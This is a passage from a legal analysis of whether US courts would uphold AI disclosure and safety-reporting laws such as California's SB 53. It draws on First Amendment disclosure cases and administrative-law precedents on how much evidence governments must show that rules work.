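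The judges applied strict scrutiny and found that California had milder options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters and teaching parents to use them. They also doubted the law's "efficacy in achieving its goals", as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, because the state had left companies to decide what counts as harmful. The ruling could matter well beyond child safety, since 18 of the 20 state privacy laws at the time also required risk assessments, according to National Law Review.

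A developer challenging SB 53 would rely on this case. It could argue that a safety framework is an opinion about a contested danger, based on the state's definition of catastrophic risk. It could add that reducing the risk means filtering what a model writes, much as the children's law led companies to filter what users saw.

California could answer that the developer is describing its own product. The majority in *Stolfi* read *NetChoice* as a case about businesses required to go beyond their products and comment on public controversies. Testing whether a model can troubleshoot a virus culture involves far less political opinion than defining hate speech. This is the better argument for the parts of SB 53 that require companies to report procedures and test results, but it is weaker for the part that requires them to explain how they judge a risk acceptable.

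Careful drafting could reduce the state's risk of losing a First Amendment challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. But the facts that are easiest to defend may be the least informative. "The model answered 70% of the questions correctly" is factual, yet an outsider cannot tell whether 70% is dangerous unless the developer explains its reasoning.

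Businesses also have a burden when they bring a facial challenge, which often asks a court to block a whole law before it takes effect. They must establish everyone and everything the law covers, and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the trade association failed to do this for the children's law as a whole, so the court lifted the injunction against most of it. The risk-assessment duty stayed blocked because it raised the same constitutional issue for every business it covered. A duty to write safety frameworks may well do so too, since it applies to a handful of similar companies.

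### The dispute over *Zauderer*'s reach

Much of this depends on how widely *Zauderer* applies, and judges hold conflicting views:

- On the broad view, it covers any factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a business's goods or services, whatever the state's purpose. Courts have used it for the origin of meat, the dangers of cigarettes and companies' reasons for buying back their own shares. The buyback example would help a state defend AI frameworks, which also explain a company's reasons.
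- On the narrow view, it covers only disclosures that prevent deception, as in the original case. A commentary from AEI takes this position, and Justice Clarence Thomas has called for the Supreme Court to reconsider *Zauderer* altogether.
- Other judges avoid the dispute by applying *Central Hudson* first and upholding the law if it passes. Judge Bernal also chose *Central Hudson* for California's training-data law, which he thought too far removed from misleading advertisements.

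A government can lose a disclosure rule when a court reads *Zauderer* more narrowly, as happened in a 2015 case on "conflict minerals", *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Congress wanted companies to report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limited *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. They added that the rule would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the government could only speculate that the disclosures would reduce the violence.

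Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought it strange that requiring a company to state a fact in every television advertisement could get lenient review, while requiring it to state the same fact in one yearly report would get stricter review. His argument is persuasive for AI, because a report on a website burdens a developer much less than a warning on every chatbot answer. But if other courts follow the majority, a state that says its AI disclosures will prevent catastrophe may have to produce evidence that nobody yet has.

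| Test | When it applies | Who bears the burden | Evidence that suffices | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The state, lightly | A plausible problem and a reasonable link to the disclosure; usually no data | The law stands |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The state | Studies (including from elsewhere), anecdotes or common sense, but not bare assertion | Either side may win |
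| Intermediate scrutiny under *Turner* and *Paxton* | Rules that burden speech only incidentally or regardless of its content | The state | Substantial evidence for a reasonable prediction; less where the link is obvious | The law often stands |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The state, heavily | Proof of a real problem, and that milder measures would not solve it | The law falls |

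## Three recent cases on whether a reporting law must be shown to work

In three recent cases, federal judges in the western states have ruled on reporting laws after challengers argued that the state could not show the reports would do any good. Oregon's law covers drug prices, and California's three cover greenhouse-gas emissions, climate-related financial risks and AI training data. The results depended heavily on what the state claimed the reports would achieve and whether the judges considered the reports commercial speech.

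### Oregon's drug prices

Oregon's law applies when a drug costs at least $100 a month and its list price has risen by 10% or more in a year. The manufacturer must tell a state agency what it spends to make, market and distribute the drug, how much profit it earned, the ten highest prices paid abroad, and what contributed to the price increase. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release.

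The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued in 2019 and won in the trial court in 2024. Judge Michael Mosman thought the reports were commercial speech, but he refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because companies had to justify themselves on a controversial subject. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and ruled for PhRMA, partly because the state had no data showing that the law would "actually reduce the cost of prescription drugs in Oregon".

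In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed, two to one. Judge Lucy Koh wrote that Oregon had never claimed the reports themselves would lower prices. The legislature had said it wanted to make manufacturers accountable and help buyers negotiate discounts. Koh thought it "common sense" that publishing facts about prices and costs would do this, so the state did not need a study.

Oregon had to explain what the information was for, because consumers' curiosity is generally not enough to justify compelling speech. Koh accepted that drug buyers know much less than sellers and could bargain better with more information. Oregon is itself a major buyer, and its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in Medicaid and the children's health program. The state did not have to prove that any buyer had read a report or received a discount.

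The facts in the court's opinion give some reason to doubt that buyers learn much from the reports. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report, and the agency has never published anything claimed as a secret. State officials can see the withheld figures, but private buyers cannot. Koh did not weigh this when she decided that the reports would help buyers negotiate.

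Supporters of the law did offer evidence about prices. Vermont passed a similar law in 2016, and over the next four years the number of drugs with price increases large enough to require a report fell by 79%. Koh mentioned the figure in a footnote as a correlation and did not rely on it. She was right to be cautious, because a company can avoid reporting by raising its price slightly less. Suppose the prices of 100 drugs would each have risen 12%, and a 10% threshold leads the makers of 79 of them to settle for 9%. Reportable increases fall by 79%, but the average increase falls only from 12% to 9.6%.

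### Filing a report and speaking to the public

Koh distinguished between a company that must speak to its customers, as Berkeley's phone shops had to, and one that must file a report with an agency, which may then publish it. The Supreme Court had pointed to the same difference in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court struck down that rule but said the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself. Oregon had chosen this method, which Koh counted as a reason to find Oregon's law no broader than necessary.

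Koh would also have used the distinction to choose the test. PhRMA wanted judges to presume that strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, applies to every compulsory report unless its content is commercial. Koh pointed out that this would endanger the yearly tax form on which American charities describe their missions, accomplishments and finances. The form is public and not commercial, so the government would have to defend it under strict scrutiny. She preferred to reserve that test for political or ideological statements, but she did not have to choose because Oregon won under either approach.

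Judge Carlos Bea dissented on part of the law. He accepted the duty to report prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market, but objected to making companies give their reasons for a price. A Ford dealer, he wrote, does not tell the buyer of a pickup truck how managers in Dearborn expect rivals to price their trucks or what tariffs they forecast. Discussions of drug prices might also cover how angry an increase would make the public and whether the government would step in. Bea therefore considered the reasons non-commercial speech. Oregon did not claim that the duty to give them could survive strict scrutiny, so in his view the state would lose without any inquiry into whether the reports work.

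He also rejected Koh's distinction between filing a report and speaking to customers. Bea instead asked whether sellers would normally disclose such information when proposing a sale. In his view, a price is commercial speech and a company's strategy is not, whether they appear in an advertisement or a government filing.

Koh thought Bea had exaggerated what companies had to disclose. Oregon's lawyer had told the judges that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be an acceptable answer. While the appeal was pending, the agency also made the detailed narrative voluntary, though the statute still required companies to report the factors. These concessions probably made the law easier to defend, but they also made it less useful, because an insurer that learns only that costs rose and investors wanted a return gains little to bargain with.

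PhRMA petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review (No. 25-1018). Unless the justices overturn it, Koh's ruling binds federal trial judges in California, where companies have brought several of the other disclosure cases.

### California's emissions reports

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse-gas emissions in three categories:

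- Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers the production of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. A trial judge refused to block either law, and the groups appealed.

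A three-judge panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain standardized facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, lenders and insurers. The majority's view of commercial speech is broader than Koh's, since the reports do not describe anything the company sells. The majority compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

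California had argued that these reports would both inform investors and reduce emissions, and the majority accepted both claims under intermediate scrutiny. On emissions, the judges credited studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. Those figures match the research on British companies and American facilities that the Environmental Defense Fund had cited to the court. So a state can sometimes satisfy judges applying intermediate scrutiny that disclosure reduces harm. California succeeded because economists had already studied the same kind of mandate elsewhere and could measure the result in tonnes.

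The state failed to support a third goal, preventing misleading advertising. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. California had also pointed to companies that use green branding while lobbying against climate bills, but the judges did not think this was inherently misleading. This failure did not matter because the other two goals were enough.

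Scope 3 reports describe what other businesses do, so the majority considered them non-commercial and applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect data from suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages, and the judges doubted that either would be accurate enough. They thought the reports were too remotely connected to investment decisions. They also thought California could instead encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. The state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

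That evidence may be hard to get without a mandate. Studies of voluntary reporters would mostly cover companies that already wanted to cut emissions, so they would provide little evidence about other companies. Casper and colleagues described this circular problem in the policy debate.

Blocking Scope 3 could also make the remaining duty to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions less effective. A company can reduce its own reported emissions by paying a supplier to run its dirtiest process. Those emissions then fall under Scope 3, and if the supplier is too small to be covered, nobody has to report them. If companies covered by SB 253 shift emissions to suppliers, as American power companies shifted them to plants that did not report, the law will cut total emissions by less than the studies suggest.

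The climate-risk reports failed for a different reason. The majority objected that SB 261 makes companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy, all within a framework the state prescribes. It considered these predictions and judgments subjective statements on a politically contested subject. It again found too little evidence that the reports would reduce emissions, and suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

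A limit on emissions might cost a refinery far more than a report every two years. But strict scrutiny protects a company's freedom of speech, not its profits, so a more expensive rule can count as less restrictive if it doesn't force the company to speak.

Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws completely. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. His position resembles Bea's. If the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court adopted it, California would have to meet strict scrutiny for every part of both laws.

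The ruling is preliminary, and California can still submit evidence about Scope 3 at trial. Either side had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline. The trial judge must also decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. The statute contains a clause meant to allow this, but WilmerHale warns that the whole law could fall if the judge finds that Scope 3 cannot be separated.

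A state's description of its goals can also be disputed in court. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025), California had previously disclaimed the aim of reducing emissions. The majority accepted that aim anyway, but a state would be wiser to name every goal it may need in the statute or the legislative record.

### California's training-data law

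In March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, the training-data law, after finding the evidence thin on both sides under *Central Hudson*. The Ninth Circuit scheduled argument in xAI's appeal for 18 November, nine days after *Sanchez*, which both sides can cite.

California can argue that a summary of training data, much like a Scope 1 report, states facts about the company's own product. The summary is meant to inform people, and *Stolfi* allows judges to rely on common sense in accepting that publication does so. *Sanchez* also lets the state point to readers other than chatbot users. An investor or insurer may want to know whether a model was trained on copyrighted books, because the developer could owe their authors a lot of money.

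xAI can reply that Oregon identified buyers who would use the reports in price negotiations. Someone who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot does not negotiate, and might read a list of datasets without learning which chatbot gives better answers. The two dissents help xAI too, though less than they would if a majority had adopted them.

California would be safer in court with some evidence that the disclosures work. A survey that showed chatbot customers the disclosures and asked which product they would choose might cost less than one round of legal briefs. The state should also avoid claiming that AI companies deceive the public unless it can document the deception, since a similar claim about green advertising failed in *Sanchez*.

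A developer may also object that publishing the details of its training data takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. PhRMA made this argument against Oregon and lost. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about pesticide data. Under that decision, a company that submits secrets knowing that the government may publish them has little basis for a takings claim, as long as the conditions of submission are rationally related to a legitimate public interest. A state therefore needs almost no evidence that its law works to defeat this claim.

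The argument could be stronger for an AI developer than it was for PhRMA. The court stressed that drug companies operate in a highly regulated market and should expect to disclose information, and that Oregon's agency would decide case by case whether to publish a trade secret. Chatbots have a much shorter history of regulation, and AB 2013 requires developers to publish the information themselves.

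### How the test and the goal interact

| Reporting duty | Test the judges applied | Evidence that it informs people | Evidence that it reduces harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: drug prices and reasons for increases | *Central Hudson* | Common sense | Not needed, since Oregon did not claim it | Upheld |
| California: a company's own emissions | *Central Hudson* | Accepted | Studies showing cuts of 7–8% | Stands for now |
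| California: value-chain emissions | Strict scrutiny | Unreliable data, remote link to investors | None | Probably unconstitutional |
| California: climate-risk reports | Strict scrutiny | Milder ways to inform investors | Insufficient | Probably unconstitutional |
| California: AI training data | *Central Hudson* | Thin on both sides | Not an aim of the law | Stands for now |

Judges applying *Central Hudson* required little evidence that a report would inform people. California could show that its reports would reduce harm only where it had measured results from similar laws. Neither goal was enough under strict scrutiny. Good evidence about Scope 3 would have removed one of the judges' objections, but California would still have had to show that voluntary reporting or its own estimates would not suffice.

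The evidence may also have influenced the choice of test. Scope 1 reports are standardized, accurate and well studied, while Scope 3 reports often rely on estimates and have little research behind them. Judges who doubt that a report is useful to investors may also be less likely to call it commercial speech. If so, evidence that people use a report could help a state even before the judge considers whether the law works.

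None of the three cases concerned a safety law for frontier AI, and xAI's lawsuits against state AI laws concern training data, algorithmic discrimination and fake nude images. We can therefore only infer how judges would treat SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the answer probably differs from one duty to another.

### Confidential incident reports

Incident reporting should be the easiest of SB 53's duties to defend. A developer reports an event that has already happened, involving its own model, to a state office that will publish only anonymized totals. In *Stolfi*, Koh compared Oregon's law to many such reporting duties, including the reports that medical device makers must file with the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have hurt someone. A judge who struck down SB 53's incident-reporting duty would have trouble explaining why the other reporting duties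 are constitutional.

A developer's best argument is that the reports are not commercial speech. No company would tell a customer during a sale that its model had nearly killed someone, so the reports would fail Bea's test. If every non-commercial report faces strict scrutiny, as PhRMA argued, California would have to show that voluntary reporting is not enough. The developer could add that deciding whether an event "materially" risked death requires an opinion, and that *NetChoice* applied strict scrutiny to confidential assessments.

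California has good answers. An engineer who decides whether a failure could have killed someone makes a technical judgment about a product, whereas the businesses in *NetChoice* had to decide what content harms children. The state can also show that the duty directly serves its goal, because officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about. OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach is evidence that companies may be slow to report without a binding deadline, although SB 53 would probably not have covered that breach.

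The state would still be wise to record what its officials do with the reports. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors to the state. That case concerned freedom of association, so it does not control a dispute over incident reports. But one weakness in California's defense was that its officials had hardly ever used the donor lists to start or advance an investigation. If the Office of Emergency Services never uses the incident reports it receives, a developer could make the same point.

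### Published safety frameworks

Judges could reasonably disagree about what kind of speech a developer's framework is.

California would probably start with *Stolfi*, which allowed Oregon to require a manufacturer to state the factors behind a price increase because a company's actual reasons are historical facts, even when the subject is controversial. A developer's framework similarly describes which tests it runs, who reviews the results and what happens when a model passes a threshold. SB 53 lets the developer choose its thresholds and does not make it agree that AI is dangerous. Critics complain that a developer could write that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk. That freedom weakens the law as a safety measure but helps the state in court, because the developer is not being forced to repeat the government's view.

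A developer would respond by citing *X Corp.* and the ruling on SB 261. California made social media companies explain their policies on subjects the state had chosen, such as hate speech, and the Ninth Circuit found that this compelled opinions. SB 53 also makes developers explain their policies on subjects the legislature chose, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must say publicly how much risk is acceptable, which is a moral and political question.

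California could reply that the government also chooses what goes on a nutrition label. Koh made this comparison in *Stolfi* and added that readers understand who chose the categories. The comparison works for a duty to report how many tests a company ran, but less well for a duty to justify a threshold, because a food company does not have to defend the amount of sugar in its cereal.

The framework also needs a connection to some transaction. *Sanchez* offers one, because a developer whose model caused a billion dollars of damage could face ruinous lawsuits, and its investors and insurers would want to know how it manages that risk. Businesses that build products on a model have a similar interest. But the legislature wrote SB 53 to protect the public, and a developer would argue that investors are an afterthought. If Bennett's view prevailed, California would probably lose this argument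 and have to rely on Koh's suggestion that ordinary reports do not face strict scrutiny.

That suggestion applies most clearly to reports filed with the government, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks themselves. The legislature could amend the law so that developers file their frameworks with a state office, which posts them. Readers would see the same documents, and the state could cite *Riley* as Oregon did. This change would add little burden, but nobody can be sure how much weight a judge would give it.

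If a judge did apply *Central Hudson*, California should defend the framework duty mainly as a way to inform people, and say who would use the information. Business customers could compare developers, insurers could set premiums, and legislators could decide whether to require audits. Each of these uses is plausible without a study. The claim that frameworks prevent catastrophes would need much more support. The emissions studies measured how reporting a gas affected the amount emitted, and no comparable study exists for safety frameworks. Courts accept evidence from other places, but a judge might not accept evidence about power plants as proof about AI.

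### Assessments of future catastrophic risk

SB 53's duties to summarize risk assessments are the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because an assessment usually mixes test results with predictions and value judgments. A judge might treat the parts differently, as these invented sentences illustrate:

| Sentence in an assessment | Closest precedent | Test a judge would probably apply |
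|---|---|---|
| "The model answered 186 of 300 questions about virus culture correctly." | A company's own emissions | *Central Hudson*, perhaps *Zauderer* |
| "We added a filter because the score passed our threshold." | Oregon's reasons for a price increase | *Central Hudson*, though Bea would disagree |
| "The model is unlikely to help a novice build a weapon in the next two years." | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
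| "The remaining risk is acceptable because the model's benefits are large." | Climate-risk reports, *X Corp.* | Strict scrutiny |

The uncertain case matters most because readers mainly want to know what the test results mean for real danger. A developer would argue that judging this danger is the kind of forecast the majority rejected in *Sanchez*. Scientists and politicians disagree about the danger, and the answer depends on what attackers do.

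California's best reply is that the danger comes from the developer's own product. SB 261 required a retailer to report how a changing climate and future laws might affect its business, which calls for opinions about the world at large. SB 53 requires a developer to report what its model can do and what harm might follow. Drug companies make similar predictions when they warn that a medicine may damage the liver, and few people consider those warnings ideological. The reply is weaker for loss of control, where researchers disagree about basic assumptions and have no equivalent of a clinical trial.

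If a judge applied strict scrutiny to the predictions, a developer would propose milder measures, and California would have to show that none would work. California could answer a proposal for voluntary reporting fairly well, because companies can stop publishing whenever a result is embarrassing. It would have more trouble with a proposal that the state test the models itself. Requiring developers to give state evaluators access to a model compels much less speech than requiring them to write an assessment, and independent evaluators might produce more reliable results. California would have to argue that it lacks the staff, or that outsiders cannot find certain risks without the developer's knowledge. It could also point out that state testing would not reveal what the developer believes about its model.

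A judge might also suggest regulating the danger directly, as the majority did for emissions. For AI, this could mean a law requiring safeguards on any model that tests show has dangerous capabilities. Most developers would probably find such a law far more burdensome than publishing an assessment. Casper and colleagues recommend disclosure rules before limits on products. The First Amendment can reverse that order, because a state may need strong evidence to make a developer describe a risk but only a conceivable reason to make it reduce the risk, provided that the safeguard does not itself restrict speech.

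## What agencies must show when they write the rules

Illinois legislators could require yearly audits of AI developers only because they suspected that audits help. A federal agency that imposed the same audit by rule would have to publish its reasons, respond to critics and, if sued, defend those reasons in court. A court would accept any conceivable justification for the Illinois law, but it would judge the agency's rule only on the reasons the agency had given.

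Judges ask more of agencies than of legislatures because agencies are unelected and have only the powers a statute gives them. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies work, requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". States have similar laws for their own agencies.

### Automatic seatbelts

In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit all new cars with either airbags or automatic seat belts, which fasten themselves. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency, now under a new administration, repealed the rule, saying that it would cost about $1 billion and that the agency could no longer predict a significant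 benefit.

Insurers sued and won. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Its decision normally fails if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
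- gave an explanation too implausible to count as expertise or a difference of opinion

The government had argued that an agency rule needs only the minimum rationality required of a statute. White rejected this in a footnote, and the Court held the agency to a stricter standard. The agency had not discussed simply requiring airbags, although it still believed that they worked. Its lawyers later offered reasons for not requiring them, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court would not consider reasons the agency itself had not given. All nine justices agreed on this point.

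The dispute over belts was closer, and it resembles the dispute over AI mandates because the evidence was imperfect. Belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 84% with automatic belts and 34% with manual ones. The rule needed a gain of only 13 percentage points to justify its cost, but NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even five. It reasoned that buyers of the test cars were unusual, and that a device that kept the engine from starting had discouraged them from detaching the belts. (General Motors had removed that device from its 1980 Chevettes, and the gap there was still 39 points.)

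White left it to the agency to decide how far the studies applied to other drivers. But doubts about a study do not show that the belts would fail. Many people forgot to fasten manual belts, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. NHTSA had not considered this difference, or explained why it repealed the rule before looking for more evidence. Four justices disagreed and thought NHTSA's explanation adequate. Justice William Rehnquist added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh uncertainty differently from the last one.

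The agency then adopted a new rule that phased in automatic protection starting in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

White accepted that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard if it is unsure that the standard will work. Inconclusive evidence can therefore support either adopting a rule or declining to adopt one, as long as the agency deals honestly with what is known. That condition also gives existing rules some protection, because a future administration could not repeal an AI testing rule merely by pointing out that nobody has proved that it works. It would have to discuss the evidence and the obvious ways to improve the tests. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should keep this demanding version of review. If the Court moved toward Rehnquist's view instead, it would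 be easier for agencies both to adopt AI rules and to repeal them.

### Evidence at the frontiers of science

Agencies often know less than NHTSA did about seatbelts. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed an EPA order to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead is poisonous, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and no single study showed how much harm came from gasoline. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. The court rejected that argument by five votes to four, reasoning that a person can be in danger without having been hurt. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that under a precautionary statute the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

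The Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence linked benzene to leukemia at much higher levels, and it assumed that no level was safe. In a plurality opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In 1987 OSHA reissued the lower limit, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

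An AI agency bound by the Benzene standard could probably show a significant risk from cyberattacks, since several companies have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. For bioweapons, it would have to rely on written tests and a small laboratory trial in which most beginners failed.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) would support that argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, though no permanent burial site existed yet. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The commission had admitted the uncertainty and had offset this optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in the same analysis. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.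 But the commission had studied nuclear waste for years, and a new AI office would have less experience to cite.

An agency does not have to produce the missing research itself. When the Federal Communications Commission relaxed its limits on owning several media outlets, an appeals court objected that the commission knew too little about the effect on women and minority owners. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The commission had asked the public for data, received very little, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the APA imposes "no general obligation on agencies to conduct or commission" their own studies. A regulator that wants to require AI audits could therefore act without first running an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but it should ask the public for evidence and discuss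 what it receives.

### Disclosure rules with unproven benefits

Some agencies must also weigh costs and benefits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. Its losses in court show how judges can use that duty against a rule meant to inform investors.

In 2010 the SEC required companies' voting materials to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders. It expected this to improve boards and raise share prices. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. appeals court threw the rule out. The SEC had relied on two studies that the judges found unpersuasive, discounted studies that pointed the other way, and failed to estimate what companies would spend opposing the candidates.

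The second rule, from 2023, made companies disclose their daily purchases of their own shares and the reasons for them. Critics suspected that some executives used buybacks to raise the share price and, through it, their own pay. The Chamber of Commerce sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judges found the duty to give reasons constitutional under the lenient *Zauderer* test, but they ruled against the SEC because it had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem and had not answered commenters who suggested ways to measure the rule's effects. They gave the SEC 30 days to repair its analysis and vacated the rule when it failed to do so.

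If Congress had written the buyback rule into a statute, the case would probably have ended with the First Amendment ruling. An AI agency that wins on the First Amendment should still expect a court to review how it justified its rule.

*Prometheus* and the buyback ruling are hard to reconcile in tone, but their facts differed. The FCC asked for data and nobody had much, while the SEC said it could not quantify the effects of its rule and then gave too little attention to commenters who said it could. This makes rulemaking harder for AI regulators, because trade groups can afford economists who will propose a way to measure almost any effect. The agency does not have to adopt the proposed method, but it has to explain why it didn't.

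### What *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a mandate much like an audit requirement. A federal agency required some herring boats to carry observers to check their catch and to pay them up to about $710 a day. The fishermen argued that the statute did not let the agency charge them. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

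The Court did not change how judges review an agency's factual findings and policy choices, so they still defer to an agency's reasonable view of whether observers improve the data. Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must settle the limits of an agency's authority before they ask whether its decision was reasonable.

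This order of questions matters for AI because agencies have tried to regulate it under old laws. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring regular reports from developers of the largest models, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written to secure military supplies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal four months later. A judge would now decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the Act allows such a rule. If it did not, the rule would be unlawful even if the agency had conclusive evidence that the reports prevent disasters.

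By contrast, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) favored the agency. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court wanted more analysis of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far such a study should go, and said that a flaw in the study does not automatically invalidate the approval. The case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a report but no particular decision. Agencies will cite it in other disputes, but it is unclear how much it will help those that, like the SEC, must weigh costs and benefits.

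### California's rules on privacy audits and automated decisions

California has already tried to write AI-related mandates by rule. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The measure told the agency to require yearly cybersecurity audits and regular risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk, and to write rules on automated decisions.

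In its economic assessment, the agency estimated that its 2024 draft rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and reduce losses from cybercrime by $66.3 billion in 2036 alone. A twentieth of that saving would be about $3.3 billion, so the rules could be worth their cost even if the estimate was far too high. They could not be worth it if audits prevent almost no cybercrime, and the agency had no trial of its own audits showing that they prevent more than that.

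Business groups objected to the cost, and some legislators said voters had never asked a privacy agency to regulate AI. Governor Newsom warned in April 2025 that the draft rules could have unintended consequences. Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board who had sponsored Proposition 24, voted against starting the formal process.

The agency narrowed the rules considerably. It removed the definition of artificial intelligence and the provisions on behavioral advertising. The rules on automated decisions now cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important matters such as jobs, loans and health care. The draft had also barred a business from using personal data if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final text describes preventing such use only as the goal of the assessment. These changes cut the estimated first-year cost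 to about $1.2 billion.

The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but most duties have later deadlines. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by January 2027 and assess their existing uses of data by the end of that year. The first audit reports are due by April 2028 from the largest companies and by April 2030 from the smallest.

A company can avoid the duties on automated decisions by keeping a person in charge, as employers can under New York City's hiring law. California partly closed that gap by requiring that the person know how to interpret the tool's output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Even so, the agency made the rule cheaper by covering fewer decisions, and the savings it can claim from the rule should shrink accordingly.

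California law required the agency's record to contain substantial evidence that each provision was reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. Voters had already decided that there would be audits and assessments, so the agency had to justify its thresholds, deadlines and forms but did not have to prove that audits work.

### A federal rule on testing before release

No federal agency can currently make a developer submit a model for testing. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary access for up to 30 days and explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. As of early December, Congress had three major bills before it that would change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

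| Bill | Who tests the model | Government's power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models; sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards; can block a release |

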